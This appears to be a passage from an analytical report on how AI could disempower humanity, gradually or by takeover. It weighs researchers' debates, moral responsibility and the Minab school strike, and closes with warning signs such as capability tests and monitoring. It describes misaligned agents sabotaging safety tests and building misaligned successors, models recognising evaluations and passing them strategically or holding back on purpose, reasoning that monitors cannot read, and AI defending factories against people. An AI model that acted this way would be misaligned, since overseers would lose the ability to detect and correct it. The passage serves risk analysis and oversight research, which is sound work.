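Critch also worried that firms interested only in growth would quickly outcompete firms that cared about people, but Christiano thought their advantage was tiny. If most investors saved 99% of their income and one saved 95%, spending the rest on human needs, Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model in which wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, at about 31%.

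Critch answered that the growth-minded industries of rival countries might cooperate better than the countries do. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition should eliminate this kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but any two profit-seeking firms might make that deal, even if they serve their owners faithfully.

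Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as Critch told it, because the firms' true objectives in it are opaque results of training, and Critch accepted that such firms could be called misaligned. But competition is part of the explanation too, because without it owners would have much less reason to give these systems so much freedom. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for an alignment newsletter, thought that fixing either the failure of alignment or the failure of coordination would make the story implausible, and Critch agreed.

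### Davidson's dilemma

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, reached a similar conclusion about Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions may stop serving people they no longer need. He thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or leave some humans in power.

He accepts that people may no longer earn wages. But somebody will still own the companies, land and computers, and faithful AI systems could invest on the owners' behalf. If AI systems were paid, they would compete with one another, and because anyone can copy them, their wages might fall to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax them. People with no property might lose all their economic power, but the owners would not.

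Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money will choose what to consume. Those who choose badly will visibly suffer for it, and others will copy the people who are doing well. As for the state, he thinks that a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, that faithful AI would warn them if they were about to lose control, and that they are few enough to make a deal.

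Davidson therefore guesses that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of *all* humans is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He spent only a couple of days on the question and called his notes very rough. If those alternatives had a 20% chance, his ratio would still imply a 2% chance of total disempowerment, which is high for a permanent catastrophe.

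The dilemma weakens the structural account less than it might seem to. Davidson finds it quite believable that markets and states could take power away from everyone except a small elite, even if no one in that elite set out to seize it. Power would then be concentrated by structural causes. This would become an existential catastrophe only if everyone else were shut out permanently, and by then the elite might well be keeping them out on purpose.

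Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that don't seek power but do divert some resources to worthless projects of their own. People who use these systems get ahead of their neighbours, so they come to believe the diversion is harmless. Companies stop offering AI that tells the truth about the diversion, because the truth makes them look bad. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they produce. Davidson found this story coherent but unlikely, partly because people could put millions of AI researchers to work on the fault as it developed.

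### AI that serves institutions

Jan Kulveit replied that the dilemma depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks all humans could still lose their influence if it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably well. He agrees that this would not happen under a far more demanding standard, where AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection.

He expects the AI systems inside a ministry or company to serve the institution, whose nominal head may have little control over it. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century, when he had considerable say over the duties and could use the money. Today the king has almost no say. If the US government's AI served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and many people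 would fight that. If it served the state, even the president might similarly be left with little to do except approve its decisions.

| Whom does the AI serve? | Who loses influence? | Who keeps it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual owners | People who own little | The owners |
| Institutions | Citizens, and perhaps the institutions' leaders | Possibly no person |
| Its own aims | Everyone | The AI systems |

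Another commenter pointed out that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, which weakens the example of the king. Parliamentarians beheaded Charles I, and opponents overthrew James II. Later monarchs gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted, including Louis XVI in France. This history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss that nobody sought. Kulveit is still right that a title can outlast the power that went with it.

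Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's instructions. He also pointed out that states are formally supposed to protect their people, so a system that followed the state's official goals would have a reason to look after them.

Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, has sketched a possible answer. In his scenario, a government adopts an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its instructions to favour world peace and others the national interest, and the instructions become muddled as rival factions keep rewriting them. The system ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone outside it is permanently marginalised. This explains how a government's AI could fail its citizens, but the people inside the favoured structure might still be in charge, as Davidson's argument predicts.

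### Would smarter parties find it easier to cooperate?

Most of these objections assume that faithful AI advisers would help people make the agreements they need. Duvenaud takes this seriously and isn't certain that his side is right. He thinks the crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

He gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to make binding threats, since a side that can no longer back down puts the burden of avoiding war on the other. States with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they suspect it would eventually leave them powerless.

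Duvenaud also imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests, but other people in the city care only about their own growth and security and get richer faster than the representatives do. These people keep bidding for the forest, and the government taxes it. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land and then spend everything they have on rent. Davidson has a good reply to such comparisons. The human economy was never designed to provide for monkeys, whereas people would enter the age of AI owning nearly everything, in an economy that already served them.

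In another thought experiment, group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while a rival group B tells its AI to do the same but keep the group's humans in charge. A defender of the gradual account predicted that A would win and that its humans would no longer be in power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. If alignment has been solved, B's AI can compete just as A's does and let the humans decide later how to use what it gains. Keeping them alive in the meantime would take very few resources. If alignment has not been solved, B may have to spend a month or so on it while A gets ahead, but Greenblatt regards this as a one-time delay. The gradual account is much stronger if the delay recurs with every new generation of AI.

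In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called faithful AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but gave two reasons it might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to agree on how to stop it, as they did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have fully faithful AI, because a system that could organise a very effective protest could also help bring down the government. Citizens might get "hobbled" versions while the state kept the best ones. That is plausible, but such a state would be concentrating power in its own hands.

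People also ignore good advice, and better advisers don't help a leader who doesn't want to listen. One commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have warned him about price controls.

The evidence is scant and mixed. The language models that Fish and colleagues tested avoided price wars without exchanging any messages, so capable systems can sometimes cooperate easily. But the models cooperated at their customers' expense. AI systems that are good at making deals might benefit their owners and leave everyone else worse off.

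### Who controls the weapons at the end?

A slow loss of control may still end with people facing a force they can't defeat, though slow scenarios can obscure this. A Vox article took the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* to describe a world in which people become irrelevant without robot armies seizing control. Shulman objected in the comments on the essay that by the end of the story AI systems would control the armed forces or be able to build their own, and people could not win even if they united.

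Christiano agreed that he had described the end state badly. He said people would fail well before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a war. The first half of his essay covers the last period in which people could still have changed course. This period might be short, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year later.

Shulman's point makes a purely structural catastrophe harder to imagine. In Critch's story, the factories are "well-defended", and something has to defend them. If an AI system stops people from closing a factory because it wants to go on producing, it intends to keep them from regaining control, at least as a means. The last stage would then have an intending agent even if the earlier stages had none. A version without such an agent has to assume that people leave the factories running because they would starve without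 them. That could explain a delay of many years, but people could eventually build other ways to feed themselves unless someone stopped them.

Shulman also doubts that the world could stay half out of control for long. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align the next systems better and to reverse the damage. If they could no longer do this, they would go on to lose nearly everything. He allows that some countries might keep control of their AI while others lost it. His argument assumes that those who can reverse the damage also want to. The German petrol station case gives some reason to doubt this, because the companies best placed to lower prices were profiting from the high ones.

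### What if people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat people as onlookers. Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes many processes that make matters worse but, in Jedlička's view, none that slow them down. People have organised against technologies that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

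Jedlička expects the conflict to grow if AI displaces skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. People whose income depends on AI companies could form one political bloc and people who have lost their jobs another. Countries would also respond differently, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has more control over how companies deploy AI. He therefore thinks a smooth worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

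Bareis, Ackerl and Heil offer some independent support in *AI going rogue?* (2026). They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics, infrastructure or how people might respond. But they searched for papers in September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, so the finding is better evidence about the older literature, which mostly concerns AI as an autonomous agent, than about recent gradual scenarios.

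Resistance may also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddite and threshing-machine revolts were often short-lived, and that a government may emerge stronger after crushing a revolt. Critch's story suggests that even if protesters succeed in restricting AI, their country may fall behind countries that don't restrict it.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. That may be true, but it weakens the claim that people can lose control without anyone seeking it. A person or an AI system would have to decide to use those forces, with the aim of stopping people from taking power back. Resistance could then create an intention that was missing at the start, as it did in colonial Queensland.

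Jedlička doesn't rule out disempowerment or an AI takeover. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt suddenly interrupted them. His objection makes a quiet catastrophe seem less likely, but a violent one is still possible.

### Competition first, takeover later

Many of these difficulties disappear if the structural and intentional accounts describe different stages of one catastrophe. Competition could lead people to deploy misaligned AI, which could then cause the catastrophe. Although Shulman has doubts about the production web, he thinks competition is the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

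*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), for example, warns of a "misalignment cycle" in companies that hand their research over to AI agents. If the agents are misaligned, they could build misaligned successors and sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. The company might then use the successors for even more of its research, or release them without adequate safeguards. Its managers would only have wanted to do research faster than their rivals, but the agents doing the sabotage would have an aim of their own.

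A gradual loss of influence could also make a later seizure of power much easier. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely path is for people to slowly lose touch with the state until much of the military is automated, after which a coup or an unfamiliar kind of government quickly takes their remaining power. By then, plotters would need fewer people to obey them, and citizens would have fewer ways to resist.

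In these mixed accounts, the final agent intends the catastrophe but might have had no chance to cause it without the earlier changes. Kershaw similarly explained the Holocaust through both Hitler's aims and the rivalry among officials who tried to fulfil them. But Hitler's aims guided that rivalry from the start, whereas competition over AI could do much of its damage before anyone aimed at a catastrophe.

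## Who is responsible if nobody intended the outcome?

People who deliberately use AI to seize power are plainly to blame. Blame is harder to assign when companies, investors and officials all contributed to a disaster that none of them wanted. Critch and Russell classify AI's large-scale harms with this problem in mind. They place each harm in a decision tree by answering up to five questions about the people who made the technology.

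| Question about the makers | Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is one group mainly accountable for the technology? | If no, diffusion of responsibility | Employers and police use the same free program to predict arrests. People with bad scores can't find work, some of them steal, and their arrests confirm the predictions. |
| 2. Did they expect a major effect on society? | If no, "bigger than expected" | An advice chatbot spreads through groups of friends, who quit their jobs together. |
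| 3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | If no, "worse than expected" | An email assistant gains users by making them nervous about one another. |
| 4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | If no, wilful indifference | A company ignores signs that its product harms its users. |
| 5. Do they act for a state? | If no, criminal weaponisation; if yes, state weaponisation | Criminals load delivery drones with explosives; armies use AI in war. |

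Because the tree's first question is about unity, the twenty factories on the river would count as diffusion of responsibility both before the newspaper published its measurements and afterwards, when all of them knew about the harm. Knowing about the harm changes the classification only for a single company.

### Wilful indifference

Critch and Russell illustrate the fourth type with an imaginary company, X-corp. An automated system there tries out changes to the product and keeps the ones that attract users. Its tests show that the company grows faster when users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but it never seems a good time to change a profitable strategy. One arranges an outside audit, but the auditors can't make sense of the system and no law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, so the company carries on as before.

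Leaded petrol is a real example. According to Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023), an essay on the ethics of AI, Thomas Midgley, the inventor of leaded petrol, knew about lead poisoning because he had suffered from it. Less harmful ways to stop engines knocking were possible, but industry developed them only after legislators stepped in.

X-corp doesn't aim to hurt its users, so the harm has no intending agent. But the harm isn't purely structural either, because one company knows what it is doing and could stop. Two of the four directors described at the start of the report fall into the same category, the one who was certain that governments would fall and the one who knowingly took the risk.

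Many realistic AI disasters may be foreseen but unintended, because people who build the most powerful systems have already discussed the danger in public. In 2023, leading scientists and AI executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If a signatory's product later helped to cause a catastrophe, ignorance would be a poor excuse. The catastrophe wouldn't prove indifference, though, since a company can take a danger seriously, spend heavily on safety and still misjudge it.

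Executives may also argue that if they held back, a less careful rival would take their place. This is often true where the causes are structural, but philosophers disagree about whether it excuses anyone.

### Many hands, and machines that learn

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected placing all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the matter. He also rejected placing it on the organisation as a whole, because each member could then easily escape responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had contributed, what they knew, and whether they could have acted differently.

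Machines that learn make responsibility even harder to assign. Suppose a delivery robot learns its routes from experience, starts cutting across a playground and injures a child. Neither its maker nor its owner chose that route. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does, and that nobody may have enough control over a machine that learns. He called this a "responsibility gap".

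Critics reply that people can close such gaps by deciding beforehand who will be responsible for the harm. In many countries the keeper of a tiger has to pay if it mauls someone, however careful the keeper was, and a robot's owner could accept a similar duty. A 2024 European Union directive partly does this by making producers of software, including AI, liable for harm from defects even if nobody can prove that they were careless. But producers can generally escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect at the time, which is close to the situation Matthias described.

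Paying for harm is also different from being to blame for it, and the blame may fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. After the Uber crash of 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had some basis, because the driver had reportedly been watching a television show on a phone, but it did not cover the engineers who had switched off the emergency braking.

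Someone also needs the authority to assign duties in advance. A company can assign them to its staff, and a government can assign them to companies. Nobody can assign them to rival countries unless those countries agree.

### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tests the idea that people who each contribute only a tiny amount to a harm have nothing to be responsible for. In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button once, which turns every victim's switch by one step. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

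Hardly anyone thinks the new method makes the torturers innocent. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

Shelly Kagan later suggested that some of the presses must make a noticeable difference, since otherwise the victims could never get from mild pain to agony. A torturer can't know which presses these are, but on average each press causes a thousandth of the pain of each of a thousand victims. That adds up to one victim's entire pain, as in the old days. Julia Nefsky objected that there may be no single press at which the pain becomes noticeably worse, just as there is no single grain at which a few grains of sand become a heap.

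Parfit's torturers presumably want their victims to suffer, which makes them easy to condemn. Suppose instead that each button heats the home of the person who presses it, and that everyone knows what it does to the victims. Pressing it still seems wrong, at least for people who could keep warm by putting on a coat. An imperceptible contribution can therefore be wrong even if the contributor doesn't intend harm, provided they know about the harm and could avoid adding to it without giving up much.

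The river case is harder because, if the water is equally harmful at any level of pollution above what the river can safely carry away, a single firm that stops discharging achieves nothing. Kagan's average doesn't help, since the firm can see that the total is far too high. But every firm could support a stricter legal limit, and people who can do no good alone may still have a duty to help bring about a joint solution. The same applies to an insurer that drops human review because its rivals have dropped theirs.

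### Eichmann and the excuse of being replaceable

When Israel tried Adolf Eichmann in 1961 for his part in the Holocaust, he presented himself as a minor official who had carried out other people's decisions. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who reported on the trial, thought him shallow rather than monstrous and coined the phrase "the banality of evil". She did not think his shallowness reduced his guilt. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she compared a functionary who says anyone else could have done his job to a criminal who points to the crime statistics and says somebody had to commit the crimes. A court judges what one person did, regardless of the size of the organisation around that person.

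Arendt was probably wrong about Eichmann's character. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on conversations recorded in Argentina in the 1950s, in which Eichmann spoke as a committed Nazi. According to Mommsen, he also carried on after Himmler tried to stop the killing, which a man who only obeyed would be unlikely to do. These findings don't undermine Arendt's argument about guilt, because it doesn't depend on Eichmann having been thoughtless.

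A Carnegie Council essay applies Arendt's ideas to AI, but stresses that AI developers are not comparable to Eichmann. One of its concerns is that AI gives people in organisations a new excuse. A manager who follows a system's recommendation can later deny having made the decision, much as some businesses use consultants to justify what would otherwise look unethical. The essay calls this shifting of blame from people to an algorithm "moral outsourcing", a term from the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury.

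Arendt's reply to the functionary works because sending people to be murdered is wrong whoever does it, whereas buying software to cut costs is not wrong in itself. For cases in which people have done nothing criminal, Arendt had the concept of political responsibility, which members of a community bear for what it does in their name. In a 1968 lecture she separated this from guilt, which is always for something a person has done. She thought that declaring everyone guilty mainly helps the people who really are.

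### How much intention the law requires

Criminal law divides states of mind more finely. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 text that many American states have drawn on, sets out four levels that roughly match the four directors. The director who wanted governments to fall acted purposely, the one who was certain of it acted knowingly, and the one who accepted a one-in-twenty chance acted recklessly. The one who never considered the possibility was negligent if a reasonable director would have considered it.

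Genocide requires more than recklessness. International courts have generally taken the 1948 convention's "intent to destroy" a national, ethnical, racial or religious group to mean that the accused must aim to destroy the group, in whole or in part.

Some scholars think knowledge should be enough to make someone guilty of genocide. Alexander Greenawalt argued in 1999 that someone who takes part in a campaign against a group, knowing it will destroy the group, should count as a perpetrator whatever their personal aim. Otherwise an official who killed thousands out of ambition or obedience might escape the charge. Those who would require a purpose to destroy the group can answer that this purpose makes genocide a distinct crime, and that killers who lack it can still be charged with crimes against humanity.

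Courts convict some people who knew of a genocidal aim without sharing it. Radislav Krstić was a Bosnian Serb general whose troops took part in the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. In 2004 an appeals court in The Hague found that he knew others intended genocide and let them use his men and equipment, but did not share their intention. It convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35.

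A company that knowingly supplied AI for such a campaign might be an accomplice in the same way. A gradual loss of human control is different, because an accomplice must assist someone, and even Greenawalt's reading requires a campaign against a group. Recklessness and negligence fit a gradual loss of control better. But a prosecutor would have to connect one person's carelessness to a result that thousands of people produced, and after a permanent catastrophe there might be no independent court to hear the case.

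### Young's two models of responsibility

The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed Arendt's second idea in *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The homes she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat but can't pay the deposit of three months' rent, so she and her children face homelessness. Everyone she has dealt with has obeyed the law, and some have been kind to her. Her situation resembles structural violence. Young asks what the people in such a housing market owe to Sandy.

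Young compared two models of responsibility. The liability model is used to look back at a wrong and find who caused it, which usually means clearing everyone else. It works well for theft. Her "social connection" model covers people whose ordinary, lawful acts help keep an unjust structure going. They share a responsibility to change the structure, and they can fulfil it only by acting together. They are not guilty of the injustice merely because they took part. Young kept the liability model for people who commit identifiable wrongs, so a landlord who cheated Sandy would still be liable.

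How much each party should do depends on four things: its power over the structure, its privilege (how far it benefits), its interest in change, and its collective ability, meaning whether it can draw on organisations that already act together. Applied to AI, they might look like this:

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Great: they decide what to build and release | Great | Mixed: they share the danger but profit from the race | Few firms, but competition law limits agreements |
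| **Investors** | Considerable, through funding and votes | Great | Mixed | Large funds can vote together |
| **Governments** | Greatest: one law can bind every firm in a country | Some, such as tax revenue and military strength | Strong, though officials may look only to the next election | Regulators, and treaties with other states |
| **Users** | Very little alone | Usually modest | Strong | Unions, consumer groups and elections |

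On this view, governments bear the most responsibility, because they can remove the disadvantage a careful company faces when it acts alone. Developers come next. A user who cancels a subscription changes almost nothing, but a screenwriters' union that strikes over AI may change contracts across its whole industry.

Young also gave some responsibility to the victims of a structure, because they have the strongest interest in changing it and often understand it best. That sounds harsh when applied to someone like Sandy, but less so when applied to the people who might lose their influence because of AI, since most of them still have votes and money.

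Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that Young's account lets people off too lightly. Suppose an AI company ought to support a common safety rule this year and does nothing. On Young's account, it will still have the responsibility next year but no guilt for having failed to act. Because the responsibility always concerns future action, nobody is ever to blame for neglecting it, even year after year. Young feared that blame would make people defensive and more concerned with their own innocence than with the injustice. Nussbaum thought that guilt could also push people to do better.

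Nussbaum's objection holds for parties with power and a clear task, such as a government that had the votes to pass a safety law or a company that lobbied to stop it. It is weaker for ordinary users, whose part in the task is so small and vague that it is hard to say when they have failed.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Naharnet, 2026).

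The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled intelligence and command software that runs on Palantir technology. That is about one target every 86 seconds, although different teams could check targets at the same time and may have checked some in advance.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe American forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not verify it sufficiently. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

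On this account, whoever ordered the strike meant to hit the building and probably to kill the commander. Nothing published suggests that anyone wanted to kill children, and President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school intentionally. The mission's finding is compatible with that narrow claim. The mission concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead anyway, which it considered worse than negligence. In a passage quoted by Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission wrote that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". In this legal sense, someone can attack civilians wilfully without aiming to hurt them.

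The strike would fall under state weaponisation in Critch and Russell's tree, because the makers of a targeting system intend it to help a state harm someone. That classification doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to harm the people who died, which is the main question about Minab.

The UN mission's finding concerns a state, and it is much harder to say which individuals were at fault. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan also mentions severe cuts to the office that protects civilians, and says that AI was doing work that used to take human analysts hours. O'Connor adds that warnings reportedly went unheeded. This is an example of Thompson's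 problem, because the officials who cut the staff may never have seen the target list, and the officer who approved the target may have had no say over the cuts.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. If he is right, that person's share of the blame depends on what the screen showed and how long they had to check it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. A person who could only click "approve" would be in Elish's crumple zone, blamed for an outcome they had little control over.

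Armed forces made such mistakes before they had AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI features that protect civilians and therefore don't get them. By Young's standard of power, the Pentagon has the greatest responsibility to change this because it decides what to buy, but a supplier could also offer such features without being asked.

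According to O'Connor, former officials say that the AI-supported systems in the war largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Even if the officials are right, the suppliers could still be responsible, because software that works as designed can lead people to trust it too much.

The Pentagon has been investigating the strike since March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military put off a related review of the intelligence. Members of Congress called for the investigation's results in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites Bloomberg reports that Pentagon staff knew within hours that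 the United States was responsible, and that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November. Until it does, outsiders can't establish who ignored the warnings, what Maven showed the person who approved the strike, or whether that person had time to question it.

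## What warning signs would each kind of catastrophe give?

It was obvious that something terrible had happened in Minab, even though the Pentagon withheld its findings. An inquiry after a permanent loss of human control would come too late, so people would have to recognise the danger while they could still act. The signs to look for depend on whether anyone intends the outcome.

A planned takeover would be hidden, because a system or a group that revealed its aim too early would give others time to stop it. Observers would have to search for signs of it, as an auditor searches forged accounts for what an embezzler has hidden. Gradual disempowerment would happen in the open, more like inflation. At 3% a year, inflation halves the value of cash in about 23 years, although statistical offices publish every figure and no single month looks alarming. Similarly, companies announce their automation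 in press releases, and each step usually benefits whoever takes it, but the steps add up to harm, as in slow violence.

There are exceptions on both sides. People who intend a catastrophe sometimes announce it, as Hitler did when he publicly threatened the Jews with annihilation in 1939. Companies that profit from a harmful arrangement may conceal the harm, as tobacco firms did for decades. But in general, an absence of warning signs is much less reassuring if someone has a reason to suppress them.

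### Testing what a system could do

A takeover requires abilities as well as aims, and abilities are easier to test. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it uses to test whether AI models can break into well-defended systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The institute had planted a weakness for models to find in each of its earlier networks, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy.

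OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A model first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute reported at the time that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Progress can also be abrupt. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so testing only that model would have given little warning of what the next ones could do.

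The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. We therefore can't infer from the results how often the public versions would succeed against a real company. The results are more relevant to a takeover, in which a system would be trying to get around its safeguards.

Success in such a test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks in has the ability, but one that fails may have had poor tools or too little time, or may have held back on purpose. Because a model can have an ability without intending to use it, people can use tests of ability to learn when a takeover attempt would become dangerous, but not whether any system wants to make one.

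### Systems that recognise a test

Researchers test a model's aims by putting it in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does. The tests for cheating and reward-seeking work this way. Misbehavior is more informative than a clean result, because a power-seeking model would also have reason to pass.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 AI systems secretly seek power, and 99% of the other 900 pass a behaviour test. If the power-seekers don't detect the test, perhaps only 20 of them pass. They then make up about 2% of the 911 systems that pass, so the test has reduced the danger a good deal. But if the power-seekers usually detect the test, 95 of them might pass. They would then make up almost 10% of the systems that pass, nearly the same proportion as before the test.

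Some models recognise tests, as GPT-5.5 did in the experiments on reward-seeking. Researchers can try to correct for this by changing a model's internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites work by Anthropic on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Steering is promising, but it works only if researchers find the right pattern of activity to change.

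### Watching systems at work

Developers can also monitor a system after release, when it has real opportunities to do harm. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor might catch an agent that makes a mistake, attempts something unauthorised or pursues a strategy nobody approved. But many of the techniques are new, and the institute says researchers don't understand their limits well.

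One of the most useful techniques has been to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may reveal a plan to deceive its user. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that his team at Anthropic worries about relying on this technique because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Overseers may therefore learn less from the written reasoning of more capable models.

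Lindsey's team works on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. It once aimed mainly at a full understanding of models, but it now puts more effort into methods that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. These include monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, which would be useful against a system that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy them.

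None of this would detect people who planned to seize power with an obedient AI, since the system would be doing what its users wanted. Investigators would have to look at the people instead, and might ask whether a company's leaders have a better model than the one they show to auditors, or whether an army's AI systems answer to one official. Either arrangement could have an innocent explanation. The better model, for example, might still be in development. If the plotters still needed human helpers, one of them might also reveal the plan.

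### What atrocity forecasters look for

People who try to prevent genocide have long had to deal with hidden intentions. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, told his headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and orders to register the Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected that the registration was meant to help exterminate them. Headquarters refused to let Dallaire seize the weapons, and the genocide began in April. Historians still argue about how reliable the informant was, but the warning was about as specific as outsiders can expect.

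Often there is no informant, and sometimes no one has formed an intention yet. If Browning's account of the Holocaust is right, an investigator in 1940 would have found no decision to murder Europe's Jews, although the persecution was already severe. Forecasters therefore look for conditions that make mass killing more likely, whether or not anyone has decided on it.

The United Nations' *Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2014) lists 14 risk factors. They include signs of an intent to destroy a protected group and signs of a plan or policy to attack civilians. Most of the others concern circumstances, such as armed conflict, weak state institutions, a record of past abuses, and the capacity to commit atrocities. The framework treats motive and capacity as separate factors, so a government that had acquired the means could cause concern even if its purposes were unclear.

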